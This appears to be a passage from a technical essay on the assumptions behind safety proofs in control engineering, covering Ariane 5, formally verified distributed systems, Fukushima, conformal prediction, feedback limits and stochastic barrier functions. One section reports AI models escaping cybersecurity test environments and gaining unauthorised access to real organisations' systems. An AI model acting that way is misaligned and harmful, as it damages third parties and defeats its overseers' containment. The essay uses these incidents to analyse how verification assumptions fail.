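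The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements and specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have revealed the failure, and simulations after the flight, using the real trajectory, reproduced it.

### The edge of verified software

Unlike the seawalls and the rocket, the three programs that Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* had formal proofs. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep copies of data on several computers and coordinate them by a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Researchers had written machine-checked proofs that the code implements the protocol correctly.

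Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. None was in the protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system. Two were in the specifications, which define what a program has to do, and three were in the verification tools.

The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a connection that can lose or duplicate packets. When a packet arrived twice, the server applied an old update on top of a newer one, and a user could then see the reply to a request while the request itself had reverted to an earlier value. Verdi's server assumed that a user's request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it received part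 of one. Another crash occurred in code generated from verified source. A server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the calculation of what it had missed ran out of memory, because the proof did not cover memory use.

When Fonseca and colleagues reported the network bugs in Chapar, the developers suggested fixes and replied that their consistency guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in the proof hold. That claim is logically correct, but it does not help a user who reads stale data when those properties fail.

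The remaining bugs were in specifications and verification tools, not in assumptions about the surroundings. IronFleet's specification did not require that each request take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the removal of duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The proof was sound, but its conclusion was weaker than most users would suppose. The developers disagreed that this was a bug, since their definition of correctness did not include the property, and they added a comment to say so. One of the tool bugs was closer to a wrong proof. If the theorem prover crashed, the build software reported success for any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

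The absence of protocol bugs in the three verified systems is fair evidence that a proof works where its assumptions hold. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a sample of 555, and all four systems had some. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, have far more users, and were studied through bug reports instead of direct inspection. The verified systems are also a small sample, and all three are research prototypes.

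### Test environments that were not closed

An assumption can also set the boundary of the modelled world. AI developers test how well their systems can attack computers, using environments that are supposed to contain only practice targets. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that this assumption had been false in some of its tests. In three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

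The assumed transition relation was incomplete here; the disturbances were not too large. The relation had no states for the real computers outside the boundary, and therefore no action that could affect them. Mexico Business News reports in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* that all three models continued to act as though they were still inside a simulation. Their behaviour fitted the environment the testers believed they had set up.

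Past success was a poor guide to whether the assumption held. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, six of the 141,006 test runs under review were affected, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three months.

### Do explicit assumptions help?

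Defenders of formal proof can reply that its assumptions are at least written down, so other people can examine them. An engineer who relies on experience and testing also makes assumptions, but may not know what they are.

Ariane 5 supports the reply only by showing what happened without such a record. The partners had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the Board found no justification for this decision in the source code. It wrote that, with so much paperwork in the project, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The Board believed that a compulsory statement of the unit's operating limits would have revealed the mismatch. It recommended that the programme identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values the equipment supplies, and check each one against the equipment's limits.

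The proofs of the verified programs recorded which code had been checked and which was merely trusted, so Fonseca and colleagues knew where to look for bugs. Their tests bypass the verified parts and concentrate on the boundary between checked and trusted code, which is typically a few hundred lines in systems of 20,000 to 54,000. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But the proofs did not stop any server from crashing, and someone still had to write the tests.

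A proof also doesn't list everything it depends on. The calculation for the interval from −3 to 3 shows the growth factor, the strongest correction and the largest disturbance, so a reviewer can question each number. The assumption that corrections act at once doesn't appear as a line, because it is built into the form of the equation. Verdi's proof left out memory in the same way, and the system ran out of memory. Wrong numbers are therefore much easier to find in a proof than omissions, and the dispute over safety proofs for AI is partly about how much a model of the world must leave out.

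Anthropic's assumption could be stated in a sentence and was quick to check. Mexico Business News reports that the company began its review on 23 July, suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. A similar check during the tests might have limited the damage to the first incident, or prevented that one too.

At Fukushima the assumption was a number that anyone in the company or the regulator could look up, and people had begun to doubt it. Between 2007 and 2009 TEPCO made a trial calculation for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast, where its standard method assumed that no tsunami would originate, and got a wave of around 15 m. A separate estimate in 2009, by the standard method, gave 6.1 m, and TEPCO responded by raising the motors of some cooling pumps. It took no interim measures against the larger wave, and the regulator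 did not press it to.

Official accounts differ in how harshly they judge this. The IAEA notes that TEPCO and the regulator wanted further study, and that TEPCO and other utilities had asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the models of where tsunamis start. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from Japan's parliament, the National Diet, calls the accident man-made and its direct causes foreseeable. The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

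Because the figure was written down, investigators could establish exactly which assumption had failed and by how much, and TEPCO had been able to discover the problem years earlier. But the written figure did not require anyone to move the generators to higher ground during the engineers' review, which was still in progress when the wave arrived.

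## Estimating disturbances and dynamics from data

When nobody knows how large a disturbance can get, the natural remedy is to use measurements, as the designers of Fukushima Daiichi did when they took their maximum flood level from historical records. In the running example, a designer who logs x and u can easily recover every past disturbance from w(k) = x(k+1) − 1.2x(k) − u(k) and choose a W that contains them all. The protection this W gives depends on the designer's other assumptions.

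### Refuting a bound and confirming one

Suppose that none of 1,000 logged disturbances exceeds 0.48 in magnitude. The log is equally consistent with a disturbance set W that runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and one that runs from −50 to 50. A later disturbance of 0.52 would refute the narrower W, but no log can confirm it, because W has to cover every future disturbance. Measurements therefore give only a lower limit on the size of W, while a safety proof needs an upper limit.

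A wider W is harder to refute, but in the running example any W that extends beyond 1 leaves no invariant set.

Control engineers turned this asymmetry into a formal test. Smith and Doyle (1989), in *Model Invalidation*, ask whether a model with noise and a bounded error in its dynamics could have produced the inputs and outputs recorded in an experiment. If not, the model is wrong; otherwise, the experiment has failed to refute it, though another experiment might. The journal version, Smith and Doyle (1992), *Model Validation*, poses the same problem. Poolla and colleagues studied the discrete-time case in 1994.

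Smith and Doyle wanted to allow for both kinds of uncertainty because the most popular methods for fitting models to data treated every discrepancy as noise. In the running example, suppose that x is 2, the correction is −0.5 and the next state is 2.5. If the growth rate is exactly 20%, the disturbance was 0.6, which is outside a W of 0.5. If the growth rate can be anywhere from 10% to 30%, a rate of 30% and a disturbance of 0.4 explain the same step. So 20% growth and a limit of 0.5 cannot both be right, but we cannot tell from this measurement which one is wrong. Allowing for more uncertainty of either kind also makes the model easier to fit, so passing the test with generous allowances is weaker evidence for the model.

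### The chance of a new record

Even without a bound on the disturbance, a designer can calculate how likely future disturbances are to exceed the largest one observed. The calculation assumes that the disturbances are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and the designer doesn't need to know the distribution.

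Take n past disturbances and m future ones. The largest of all n + m is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it is among the future ones is

m / (n + m).

(Ties can only make a new record less likely.) After 1,000 measurements, the chance that the next 1,000 steps contain a larger disturbance is 50%. To reduce this to 1%, the designer needs 99 past measurements for every future step. A robot that will work for an hour needs 99 hours of data, and a power station that will run for 40 years needs 3,960 years of wave data. With a fixed amount of data, the chance of a new record approaches 100% as the system keeps running.

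The formula gives the chance that the record is broken, but not by how much. If disturbances are spread evenly between 0 and some limit, the largest of 1,000 is almost certainly within 1% of the limit. The next 1,000 have a 50% chance of setting a new record, but it can hardly be any larger. If the chance of a disturbance larger than y falls off as 1/y², the chance of a new record is also 50%, but there is about a 20% chance that the largest of the next 1,000 is more than double the largest of the first 1,000.

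The assumption of exchangeability replaces the missing bound here, and it often fails. Winds change with the season and parts wear out. Disturbances may also depend on the state, so a controller that flies a drone closer to the ground than the test pilot did will meet different air currents. People may change their behaviour because of the controller.

### Coverage at a stated rate

Conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument to set a bound that holds at a chosen rate. For example, suppose the bound is the 90th smallest of 99 past disturbances, sorted by size. The next disturbance is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the bound. The same method can bound the error of a neural network's predictions. The rate holds even if the network is poor, although the bound will then be wide.

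Scenario methods draw N independent disturbances at random and pick the best design that copes with all of them, for example the smallest W that contains them. A new disturbance may still fall outside W. If the design has only one adjustable number, the chance of that exceeds ε only if all N draws missed the most extreme fraction ε of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. After 1,000 draws, a designer can therefore be 95% confident that the chance of a disturbance falling outside W is below 0.3% per step. Designs with more adjustable numbers need more draws for the same assurance.

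The confidence level guards against the chance that the collected log is unusually calm. The conformal figure of 90% is an average over all the logs the designer might have collected, and a bound computed from a calm log fails more often than average.

Neither method guarantees that every disturbance will stay inside W, as the invariance proof requires. If each step independently has a 99% chance of staying inside, the chance that all steps do is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. A designer can do better by treating each run as one draw and recording only its largest disturbance. With 99 recorded runs, the chance that the next run exceeds the largest recorded value is at most 1%. If it doesn't, the invariance proof covers that entire run. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. This takes the same amount of data as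 before, 99 recorded steps for each future step, and the guarantee covers only the next run.

In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) use conformal prediction where a disturbance has no obvious physical measure. Their robot arm has to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may land upside down, depending on its weight and the amount of oil, neither of which the camera shows. They train a neural network, called a latent world model, to compress the images into a list of numbers and predict how each action will change the list. The network predicts a range of outcomes for each action, and they model the disturbance as an imaginary opponent who picks the worst plausible one.

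It is hard to decide which predictions count as plausible. In a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses, driving straight past an obstacle is safe, because reversing the steering has no effect when the car isn't turning. But an opponent that could choose any prediction could choose one in which the car swerves into the obstacle, and the robot would then reject a safe action. Seo and Bajcsy therefore allow only predictions close to the network's own and exclude states unlike those in its training data. They use conformal prediction to set the size of the allowed range.

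In tests with a real arm, a safety filter built this way cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%, a large improvement but still far from invariance. Instead of requiring a known W, the method assumes that the network's uncertainty reflects the real disturbances and that the situations the robot meets resemble those used for calibration.

### Drifting data

Adaptive conformal methods drop exchangeability and correct the bound as they go. With a target of 1% misses, a typical rule raises the bound by 0.0198 after each miss and lowers it by 0.0002 after each step without one. Over T steps the bound changes by 0.02 × (misses − 0.01T), so the miss rate is

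0.01 + (change in the bound) / (0.02T).

If the bound stays within a finite range, the second term vanishes as T grows and the miss rate settles at 1%. This holds for any sequence of disturbances, even one chosen by an opponent, as long as the disturbances have some limit, which can be unknown.

A long-run average miss rate doesn't determine when the misses occur. In the running example, let the policy be u = −0.4x, the starting state 0 and the starting bound 0.5, and let ten of the first 1,000 disturbances be 0.9 and the rest at most 0.4 in size. If the large disturbances come once every hundred steps, x never goes beyond about 2.5. If they are the first ten, x reaches 3.03 on the fifth step and passes the limit of 5 on the tenth. The bound climbs to about 0.70 during those ten steps and drifts back to 0.5 over the next 990. The miss rate over the 1,000 steps is exactly 1% in both cases.

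Driving the average number of mistakes per step to zero does not solve the problem, because the total can still grow without limit (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021, *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*). This happens, for example, when mistakes occur on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

If a designer knows how fast a disturbance can change, an estimator can follow it closely enough for a proof. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, describe one that runs a model alongside the real system and infers the disturbance from the gap between the two. If the disturbance never exceeds δ and never changes faster than v per unit of time, the error of the estimate after time t is at most

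δe^(−λt) + (v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)),

where λ is the speed of the estimator. With δ = 0.5, v = 0.1 and λ = 2, the possible error falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.11 after one unit of time and approaches 0.05.

The method extends the backup controllers described earlier, which surround a predicted path with a tube wide enough for the worst disturbance. By estimating the current disturbance, the computer can predict the path more accurately and use a smaller margin around it. The proof still requires known values of δ and v and assumes that the system measures its own state perfectly. The paper suggests computing δ and v from simulations or test data, which can refute a bound but not confirm it. A sudden gust would exceed v even if its strength stayed below δ.

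### What measurements reveal about unvisited states

So far the dynamics have been known, apart from the disturbance. Suppose now that the system follows x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + u(k) + w(k), where f is unknown. If a designer has measured f(1) = 1.2 and f(2) = 2.4 without noise, these values place no restriction on f(1.5), because a function can pass through any finite set of points and take any value between them.

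The usual remedy is to assume a limit on how fast f can vary. A Lipschitz constant L for f is a number such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y.

With L = 2, the value at 1 puts f(1.5) between 0.2 and 2.2, and the value at 2 puts it between 1.4 and 3.4, so f(1.5) must lie between 1.4 and 2.2. The range widens quickly further from the measured points, and at x = 5 it runs from −3.6 to 8.4.

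L is open to the same objection as W. The two measurements show that L is at least 1.2. Further measurements can raise this lower bound but cannot establish an upper bound, because f may be steeper between any two measured points. Thorough testing can give a designer reason to believe a value of L, but it does not prove that value.

A regularity assumption of this kind is also what lets a designer rely on a bound for the next few moments. Fisac and colleagues treat the unknown part of the dynamics as a Lipschitz function of the state. If its present value is inside the assumed bound by some margin, it stays inside for at least the margin divided by the fastest rate at which the unknown part and the bound can approach each other. With a margin of 0.1 and a fastest rate of 0.5 per unit of time, the bound is good for 0.2 units. (They obtain the bound itself from a Gaussian process, a statistical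 model of the unknown function, and check it during operation.)

### How much uncertainty feedback can handle

A controller also collects data while it works, since every step reveals something about f near the current state. The question is whether it can learn quickly enough to keep the system under control. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, answer it exactly for a system with one state variable,

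y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where f is completely unknown and w has a limit that is also unknown. The controller may use any rule at all that depends on past and present observations, and there is no cap on u. The aim is to keep y bounded, which means that y never goes beyond some finite value, however large.

A slightly relaxed Lipschitz constant L measures the uncertainty. L is the infimum of the slopes M for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M|x − y| + c holds for some finite c, so f may have jumps as long as it is not too steep over long distances. A single feedback law keeps every system in the class bounded if L is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91), but at or above that value every feedback law fails on some system in the class.

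The successful law estimates f at the present state as the value observed at the nearest earlier state. It cancels this estimate and steers towards the middle of the range of states visited so far, because a state there is likely to have a close neighbour. Once the present state is close enough to an earlier one, the law can steer towards a target instead, with a remaining error that depends on the noise and on the jumps in f.

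The number 2.91 comes from the worst case. Suppose that the newest state lies a distance d outside the earlier range and that the range, including this state, now has length S. The nearest earlier state is d away, so the guess is wrong by at most Ld, ignoring c and the noise. The controller aims at the middle of the range, S/2 from either end, so the next state can lie at most Ld − S/2 outside it. The table shows how long the range can become, in multiples of the first excursion.

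| Excursion | L = 2 | L = 2.5 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 12 | 21.9 |
| 5 | no further growth | 19.8 | 48.8 |
| 8 | | 42 | 460.7 |
| 9 | | no further growth | 947.1 |

With L = 2 or 2.5, the range eventually becomes so long that a guess wrong by Ld still lands inside it. With L = 3, the errors grow faster than the range. In general each length depends on the previous two:

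S(n+1) = (L + ½)S(n) − L·S(n−1).

For L above 1, the lengths can grow forever only if the equation z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0 has real solutions. That requires (L + ½)² ≥ 4L, which gives L ≥ 3/2 + √2.

The impossibility proof uses the same calculation, with an opponent who chooses f during the game. At a new state, every value of f within Ld of its value at the nearest earlier state fits the observations. These values form an interval of length 2Ld, so for any correction the controller picks, one end of the interval puts the next state at least Ld away from the middle of the range. The opponent chooses that end, and the range grows at least as fast as in the table. Joining the chosen values with straight lines afterwards gives an ordinary function with no slope steeper than L.

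A function f that makes one feedback law fail won't necessarily make another fail. An engineer who knew f could set u = −f(y), and the next state would consist of noise alone. The failure occurs only because the controller has to act before learning enough about f.

The theorem does not guarantee safety in the sense of the earlier sections. The running example has L = 1.2, well below the threshold, but its correction is capped at 1.2, so no controller can bring it back from beyond 6. The theorem also guarantees only that the state stays bounded, not that it stays within a given limit. With L = 2.5, the range of states can grow to 42 times its first excursion before it stops growing, and the controller cannot know the size of that excursion in advance. A designer who assumes the slope limit L instead of a known W therefore cannot say in advance how far the system may stray.

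### More variables, memory and slow measurements

The threshold of 2.91 applies to systems with a single state variable. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) proves that a threshold exists for any number of variables d, and that it never rises as d increases. The threshold is at least 1.4 with two variables, below 1.141 with 100, and below 1.01975 with 1,000. For large d it approaches 1 + (log d)/(2d).

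These figures overstate the benefit of continued learning, because a controller needs only one observation if L is below 1. It can cancel the response it saw at the starting state, and each later state is then closer to the start than the one before, up to a constant. Continuing to learn raises the threshold above 1 by 1.91 for one variable and by less than 0.02 for 1,000. It helps less with many variables because the state can always move in a new direction, where the nearest visited state is far away, whereas on a line a new state can only fall between visited states or beyond one of the two ends.

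Liu shows that at or above the threshold, every feedback law fails on some system even when all the disturbances are zero. Below the threshold, one law works for every system in the class without using the values of L or the noise limit, but the eventual size of the state depends on both.

Memory in the system also lowers the threshold. *A limit to the capability of feedback* (2002) treats systems in which the next output depends on the last p outputs. It shows that no feedback law works when p and L satisfy a certain inequality. For p = 2, the inequality holds when L is above about 1.8. Guo's survey of these results, *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, leaves open whether feedback always succeeds when the inequality does not hold.

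Guo also considers a continuous system that a digital controller measures once every h units of time, where f grows no faster than L times the state plus a constant. A controller that works for the whole class exists if Lh is below about 1.39, and none exists if Lh exceeds 7.53. The survey does not settle the values in between. If L = 1 per second, measuring every second is enough, but measuring every eight seconds is not.

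Knowing the shape of f helps a lot but does not remove the limit. Guo reports that when f is a known function multiplied by one unknown number, f grows like the state raised to the power b, and the noise is Gaussian, feedback succeeds for b below 4 and can fail for b of 4 or more. Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, find the same critical value for bounded noise. Noise leaves a small error in even the best estimate of the unknown number, and a steep f multiplies that error at each step faster than new data can reduce it.

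### A finite number of mistakes

Ho and colleagues avoid these thresholds by assuming more about the system and offering a different guarantee. The designer must supply a family of models that includes the true system and whose parameters lie in a bounded range. This is realistic for many robots, because the form of their equations is often known even when their masses and friction are not. The noise level can also be unknown, but the designer must still give an upper limit for it.

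The designer also needs a method that produces a good controller for any candidate, even a slightly wrong one. At each step the algorithm applies Smith and Doyle's test, discarding the candidates that could not have produced the observations. It then uses the controller for one of the remaining candidates, and changes candidate only as far as the new evidence requires.

A mistake is any step on which the system misses a stated requirement, such as staying within 3 of the target. Ho and colleagues prove that the total number of mistakes, over unlimited time, is at most

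M(2γD/ρ + 1).

D is the width of the parameter range, and ρ is the parameter error that the controllers tolerate. M is the maximum number of mistakes they make when the error stays within ρ, and γ measures how efficiently the algorithm changes candidates. If the only unknown is a growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3, then D is 0.2, and an algorithm that always moves to the nearest surviving candidate has γ = 1. With ρ = 0.05 and M = 2, there are at most 18 mistakes. Mistakes can continue only if they provide new information, because an algorithm that learns nothing new keeps its candidate and soon stops making mistakes.

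They tested the approach on a cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it, with unknown physical parameters and limits on the state. Across 900 settings, the approach performed only slightly worse than a controller given the true system model.

A limit of 18 mistakes is little comfort if the first one destroys the machine. Ho and colleagues therefore also bound the size of the state itself:

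|x(t)| ≤ e^(αγD) (e^(−t)|x(0)| + 1.58β).

β is the largest state that can follow when the controller has the right parameters, and α is how much a parameter error adds, relative to the current state. In the running example with no cap on the corrections, disturbances of up to 0.5 and a growth factor known only to lie between 1.1 and 1.3, a controller that cancels the estimated growth has α = 1 and β = 0.5. If x starts at 3, the formula gives a guaranteed upper bound of 4.63, which is inside the safety limit of 5. The designer therefore knows before switching the machine on that learning will not take x over the limit.

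If the growth factor could be anywhere between 0 and 3, the same formula would allow x to reach 76. With the cap of 1.2 restored, the formula does not apply, because it requires that a controller with the right parameters can bring any state, however large, to within β of zero in one step.

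## Random disturbances with no upper limit

The learning results above all assume that the disturbance has some limit, even if it is unknown. Normal (Gaussian) noise has no limit, so no policy can guarantee that the state stays in the safe set forever. A designer can still calculate the exit probability, the chance that the state leaves the safe set within a stated number of steps.

### Why an exit comes eventually

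Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give an extreme case. The next state is x(k+1) = u(k) + w(k), the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and w is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Even with the best control, u(k) = 0, the state has a 32% chance of leaving the safe set at each step and about a 2% chance of staying in it for ten steps.

Milder noise only delays the system's exit from the safe set. Suppose that at every step the chance of leaving is at least p > 0, whatever the state and whatever the controller does. The chance of staying in the set for K steps is then at most (1 − p)^K, which goes to zero as K grows. For this reason, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) states its guarantees for a fixed number of steps.

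The argument needs a bounded safe set and noise with some minimum strength everywhere inside it. If the noise dies out somewhere, the state may settle there. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) shows, under technical assumptions, that a process can stay in a set forever with positive probability only if the set contains an attractor, a region the process need never leave once inside. If the safe set is unbounded, the state may also drift so far from the edge that the noise can no longer bring it back.

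### A quantity that does not rise on average

Both exceptions can be checked with one tool from probability theory. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. A gambler's wealth is an example if none of the bets favours the gambler. Ville's inequality applies to any supermartingale Z that is never negative. For any level λ,

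P(Z ever exceeds λ) ≤ Z(0) / λ.

To see why, suppose that the gambler stops as soon as the wealth exceeds λ. Average wealth on stopping cannot be higher than Z(0). It is also at least λ times the chance of having reached that level, because the gamblers who never get there have at least nothing. A gambler who starts with 1 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20. (If debts were allowed the argument would fail, because the losers could pay for any number of winners.)

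In some systems the noise is proportional to the deviation, as when an actuator is imprecise by a percentage. An example is x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + 0.5x(k)w(k), where w(k) is standard normal. The average of x² after one step is (0.64 + 0.25)x² = 0.89x², so x² is a supermartingale. A system that starts at x = 1 has at most a 1 in 25 chance of ever passing the limit of 5. The noise has no upper limit, but it vanishes at the attractor, 0.

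A robot moves away from an obstacle at 0 according to x(k+1) = x(k) + 1 + w(k), where w(k) is an unbounded random disturbance. The expected value of e^(−2x) stays constant, and e^(−2x) exceeds 1 only when the robot has passed the obstacle. If the robot starts at x = 3, the probability that it ever passes the obstacle is therefore at most e^(−6), or about 0.25%.

Neither trick works for the balancing robot in steady random wind. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, cite Harold Kushner's result that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. They therefore let the quantity rise on average, but only at a limited rate. If the quantity is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe, and rises on average by at most β per unit of time, the chance of becoming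 unsafe within time T is at most the quantity's starting value plus βT. With a starting value of 0.01 and β = 0.001, the bound is 11% after 100 units of time and reaches 100% after 990, when it stops being useful.

### An exit bound for a fixed number of steps

Cosner and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to barrier functions. Let h be positive inside the safe set and negative outside, with a largest value M. The controller must keep the average from falling too fast:

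average of h(x(k+1)), given x(k), ≥ αh(x(k)), with α slightly below 1.

To bound the chance of an exit within K steps, define

Z(k) = Mα^(−K) − α^(−k)h(x(k)).

Z is never negative during those K steps, because h is at most M and α^(−k) is at most α^(−K). It does not rise on average, because the growing factor α^(−k) makes up for the permitted fall in h. If h becomes negative at any step, Z exceeds Mα^(−K). Ville's inequality then gives

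exit probability ≤ 1 − (h(x(0))/M) α^K.

The general version has two more symbols. The number δ is added to the right-hand side of the condition on h, and is negative if the controller cannot quite meet the condition as it stands. The number γ is a tolerance, so that an exit counts only when h falls below −γ. If δ is at least −γ(1 − α), the bound is

1 − [(h(x(0)) + γ)/(M + γ)] × [(Mα + γ + δ)/(M + γ)]^K,

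and a second formula covers lower values of δ.

If γ = 0, δ = 0 and the system starts at the maximum of h, the bound is 1 − α^K. For α = 0.999, it is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. A controller that acts 100 times a second reaches 1,000 steps in ten seconds.

The true exit probability can be far lower than the bound. Suppose that the state must stay between −5 and 5, and that the controller can cancel all past deviation, so that each new state is just the latest disturbance, with a standard deviation of 1. With h = 25 − x², the average of h after any step is 24, so α is 24/25 = 0.96. The bound for 100 steps is 98%, but if the disturbances are normally distributed, the true probability is about 0.006%.

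In this calculation the average of h is 24, although the controller aims at a state where h is 25. Noise in x always lowers the average of a concave function such as 25 − x² (Jensen's inequality), so a safety filter that uses the average disturbance overestimates safety. Cosner and colleagues bound this reduction by half the largest curvature of h times the total variance of the noise, here ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, and build the bound into the filter as a margin.

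They tested this in four simulations. The first compared the bound with 500 one-second runs of a system with one state variable, a limit of 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2. The second used an inverted pendulum that may lean at most 30 degrees, with 500 one-second runs of 100 steps from each of many starting states. In the third, a controller kept pushing a point mass in a unit square into a wall. Over 500 runs, a filter that allowed for noise produced fewer and smaller violations than one that ignored it, though the theoretical bound was far above the observed failure rate. In the fourth, a four-legged robot walked a path 7 m long and 1 m wide, 50 times under each of three controllers. The noise-aware filter again had the fewest and smallest violations, and the controller with no safety filter had the largest.

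These tests support the filter more than the bound. *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues, 2023) applies the same theorem to a drone with α = 0.9975 and 333 control steps a second. For a two-second flight, the bound on the exit probability is at least 81%. In tests on real hardware with an unmodelled 0.55 kg load swinging below the drone, the filter had no safety violations, while a controller that had learned only the average disturbance failed in some flights.

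### Tighter bounds and what they cost

The 2024 paper replaces Ville's inequality with one that the statistician David Freedman proved. It needs two facts about the noise: that h never lands more than J below its predicted average in one step, and that the variance of h from step to step is at most s². With a = α^K h(x(0))/J and v = Ks²/J²,

exit probability ≤ (v/(a + v))^(a+v) × e^a.

Suppose h starts at 5, never exceeds 10 and does not fall on average, with J = 1 and s = 0.1. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that h falls below zero within 100 steps at 50%, and Freedman's bounds it at 0.3%. A large fall in h would have to come from many small ones in a row, which is unlikely, and Ville's inequality does not take this into account. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is tighter whenever α^K h(x(0)) is at least Ks²/J and at least 2.6J below the maximum of h.

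Freedman's bound also works when h has no maximum. One example is a simulated two-legged robot that walks around an obstacle, where h is the distance to the obstacle and the bound is checked against 5,000 trials. A simpler test simulates x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + w(k) for up to 400 steps with three kinds of noise that never exceed 1 in size. A worst-case analysis can guarantee only that x stays above −100, but the typical spread of x is about 4. Freedman's bound is much closer to the simulated results, though still conservative.

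Normal noise does not qualify, because it has no largest fall J. A designer can work around this by cutting the noise off at six standard deviations and adding the chance of a larger draw, about two in a billion per step, to the failure probability.

Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, keep Ville's inequality but give the designer more choice in the quantity it applies to. For the system that cancels all past deviation, the designer can replace the square of x with its 24th power. Its average under normal noise is about 3.2 × 10¹¹, and its value at the limit is 5²⁴, about 6 × 10¹⁶. Dividing the first by the second gives a chance of at most 1 in 190,000 per step of exceeding the limit, so the bound for 100 steps drops from 98% to 0.05%. But the average depends almost entirely on rare, large draws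 of the noise, so the bound is only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of them.

### A guarantee of certain safety that failed

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) considers continuous-time systems with Brownian noise, the continuous counterpart of adding an independent normal draw at every step. It claims that if the average rate of change of h is always at least −h, a system that starts in the safe set stays there forever with probability 1, rather than with a probability that decays with time. The condition is attractive because it resembles the ordinary barrier condition and does not require unlimited corrections.

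*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes with a single example the claim that the barrier condition keeps a system safe with probability 1. Let x be Brownian motion with no control, let the safe set be x ≥ 0, and let h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h everywhere in the safe set, so the condition holds. But from x = 1, the motion has a 32% chance of crossing zero within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100.

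The proof divides time into intervals according to whether h is above or below a chosen level, and shows by induction that an inequality holds on every interval. But the intervals may not cover all of time. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period that follows, however short. All the later intervals therefore shrink to that single moment, and the induction never gets past it.

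So and colleagues list five later papers that had used the guarantee. Clark had also proposed a reciprocal barrier function, which goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set, and had proved it safe by the same method. So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample, but they found a different proof that works. From it they derive a corrected condition for h. If h has an average rate of change μ and noise of strength σ, the controller must ensure that

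μ ≥ σ²/h − h²c(h),

where c is some increasing function with c(0) = 0.

The new term σ²/h makes the condition hard to meet near the edge. If σ is 1, the controller must push h up at a rate of about 100 when h is 0.01, and about 1,000 when h is 0.001. No motor can do this all the way to the edge. Even a push that grows without limit may be too weak, as So and colleagues show. If μ/σ² grows like h^(−1/2) near the edge and the noise does not vanish there, the system still has a positive chance of reaching the edge. If μ/σ² grows like 1/(2h) or faster, the system never reaches it.

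The condition is easier to meet if the noise fades near the edge. For σ = 0.5h, the new term is only 0.25h, so a push of 0.0025 is enough at h = 0.01. This requires continuous time, in which the controller can respond to noise before it builds up. If the same noise arrives in steps, as h(k+1) = h(k)(1 + 0.5w(k)), any draw of w(k) below −2 makes h negative. The chance of such a draw is 2.3% at every step, however small the noise has become, so an exit is again certain in the long run.

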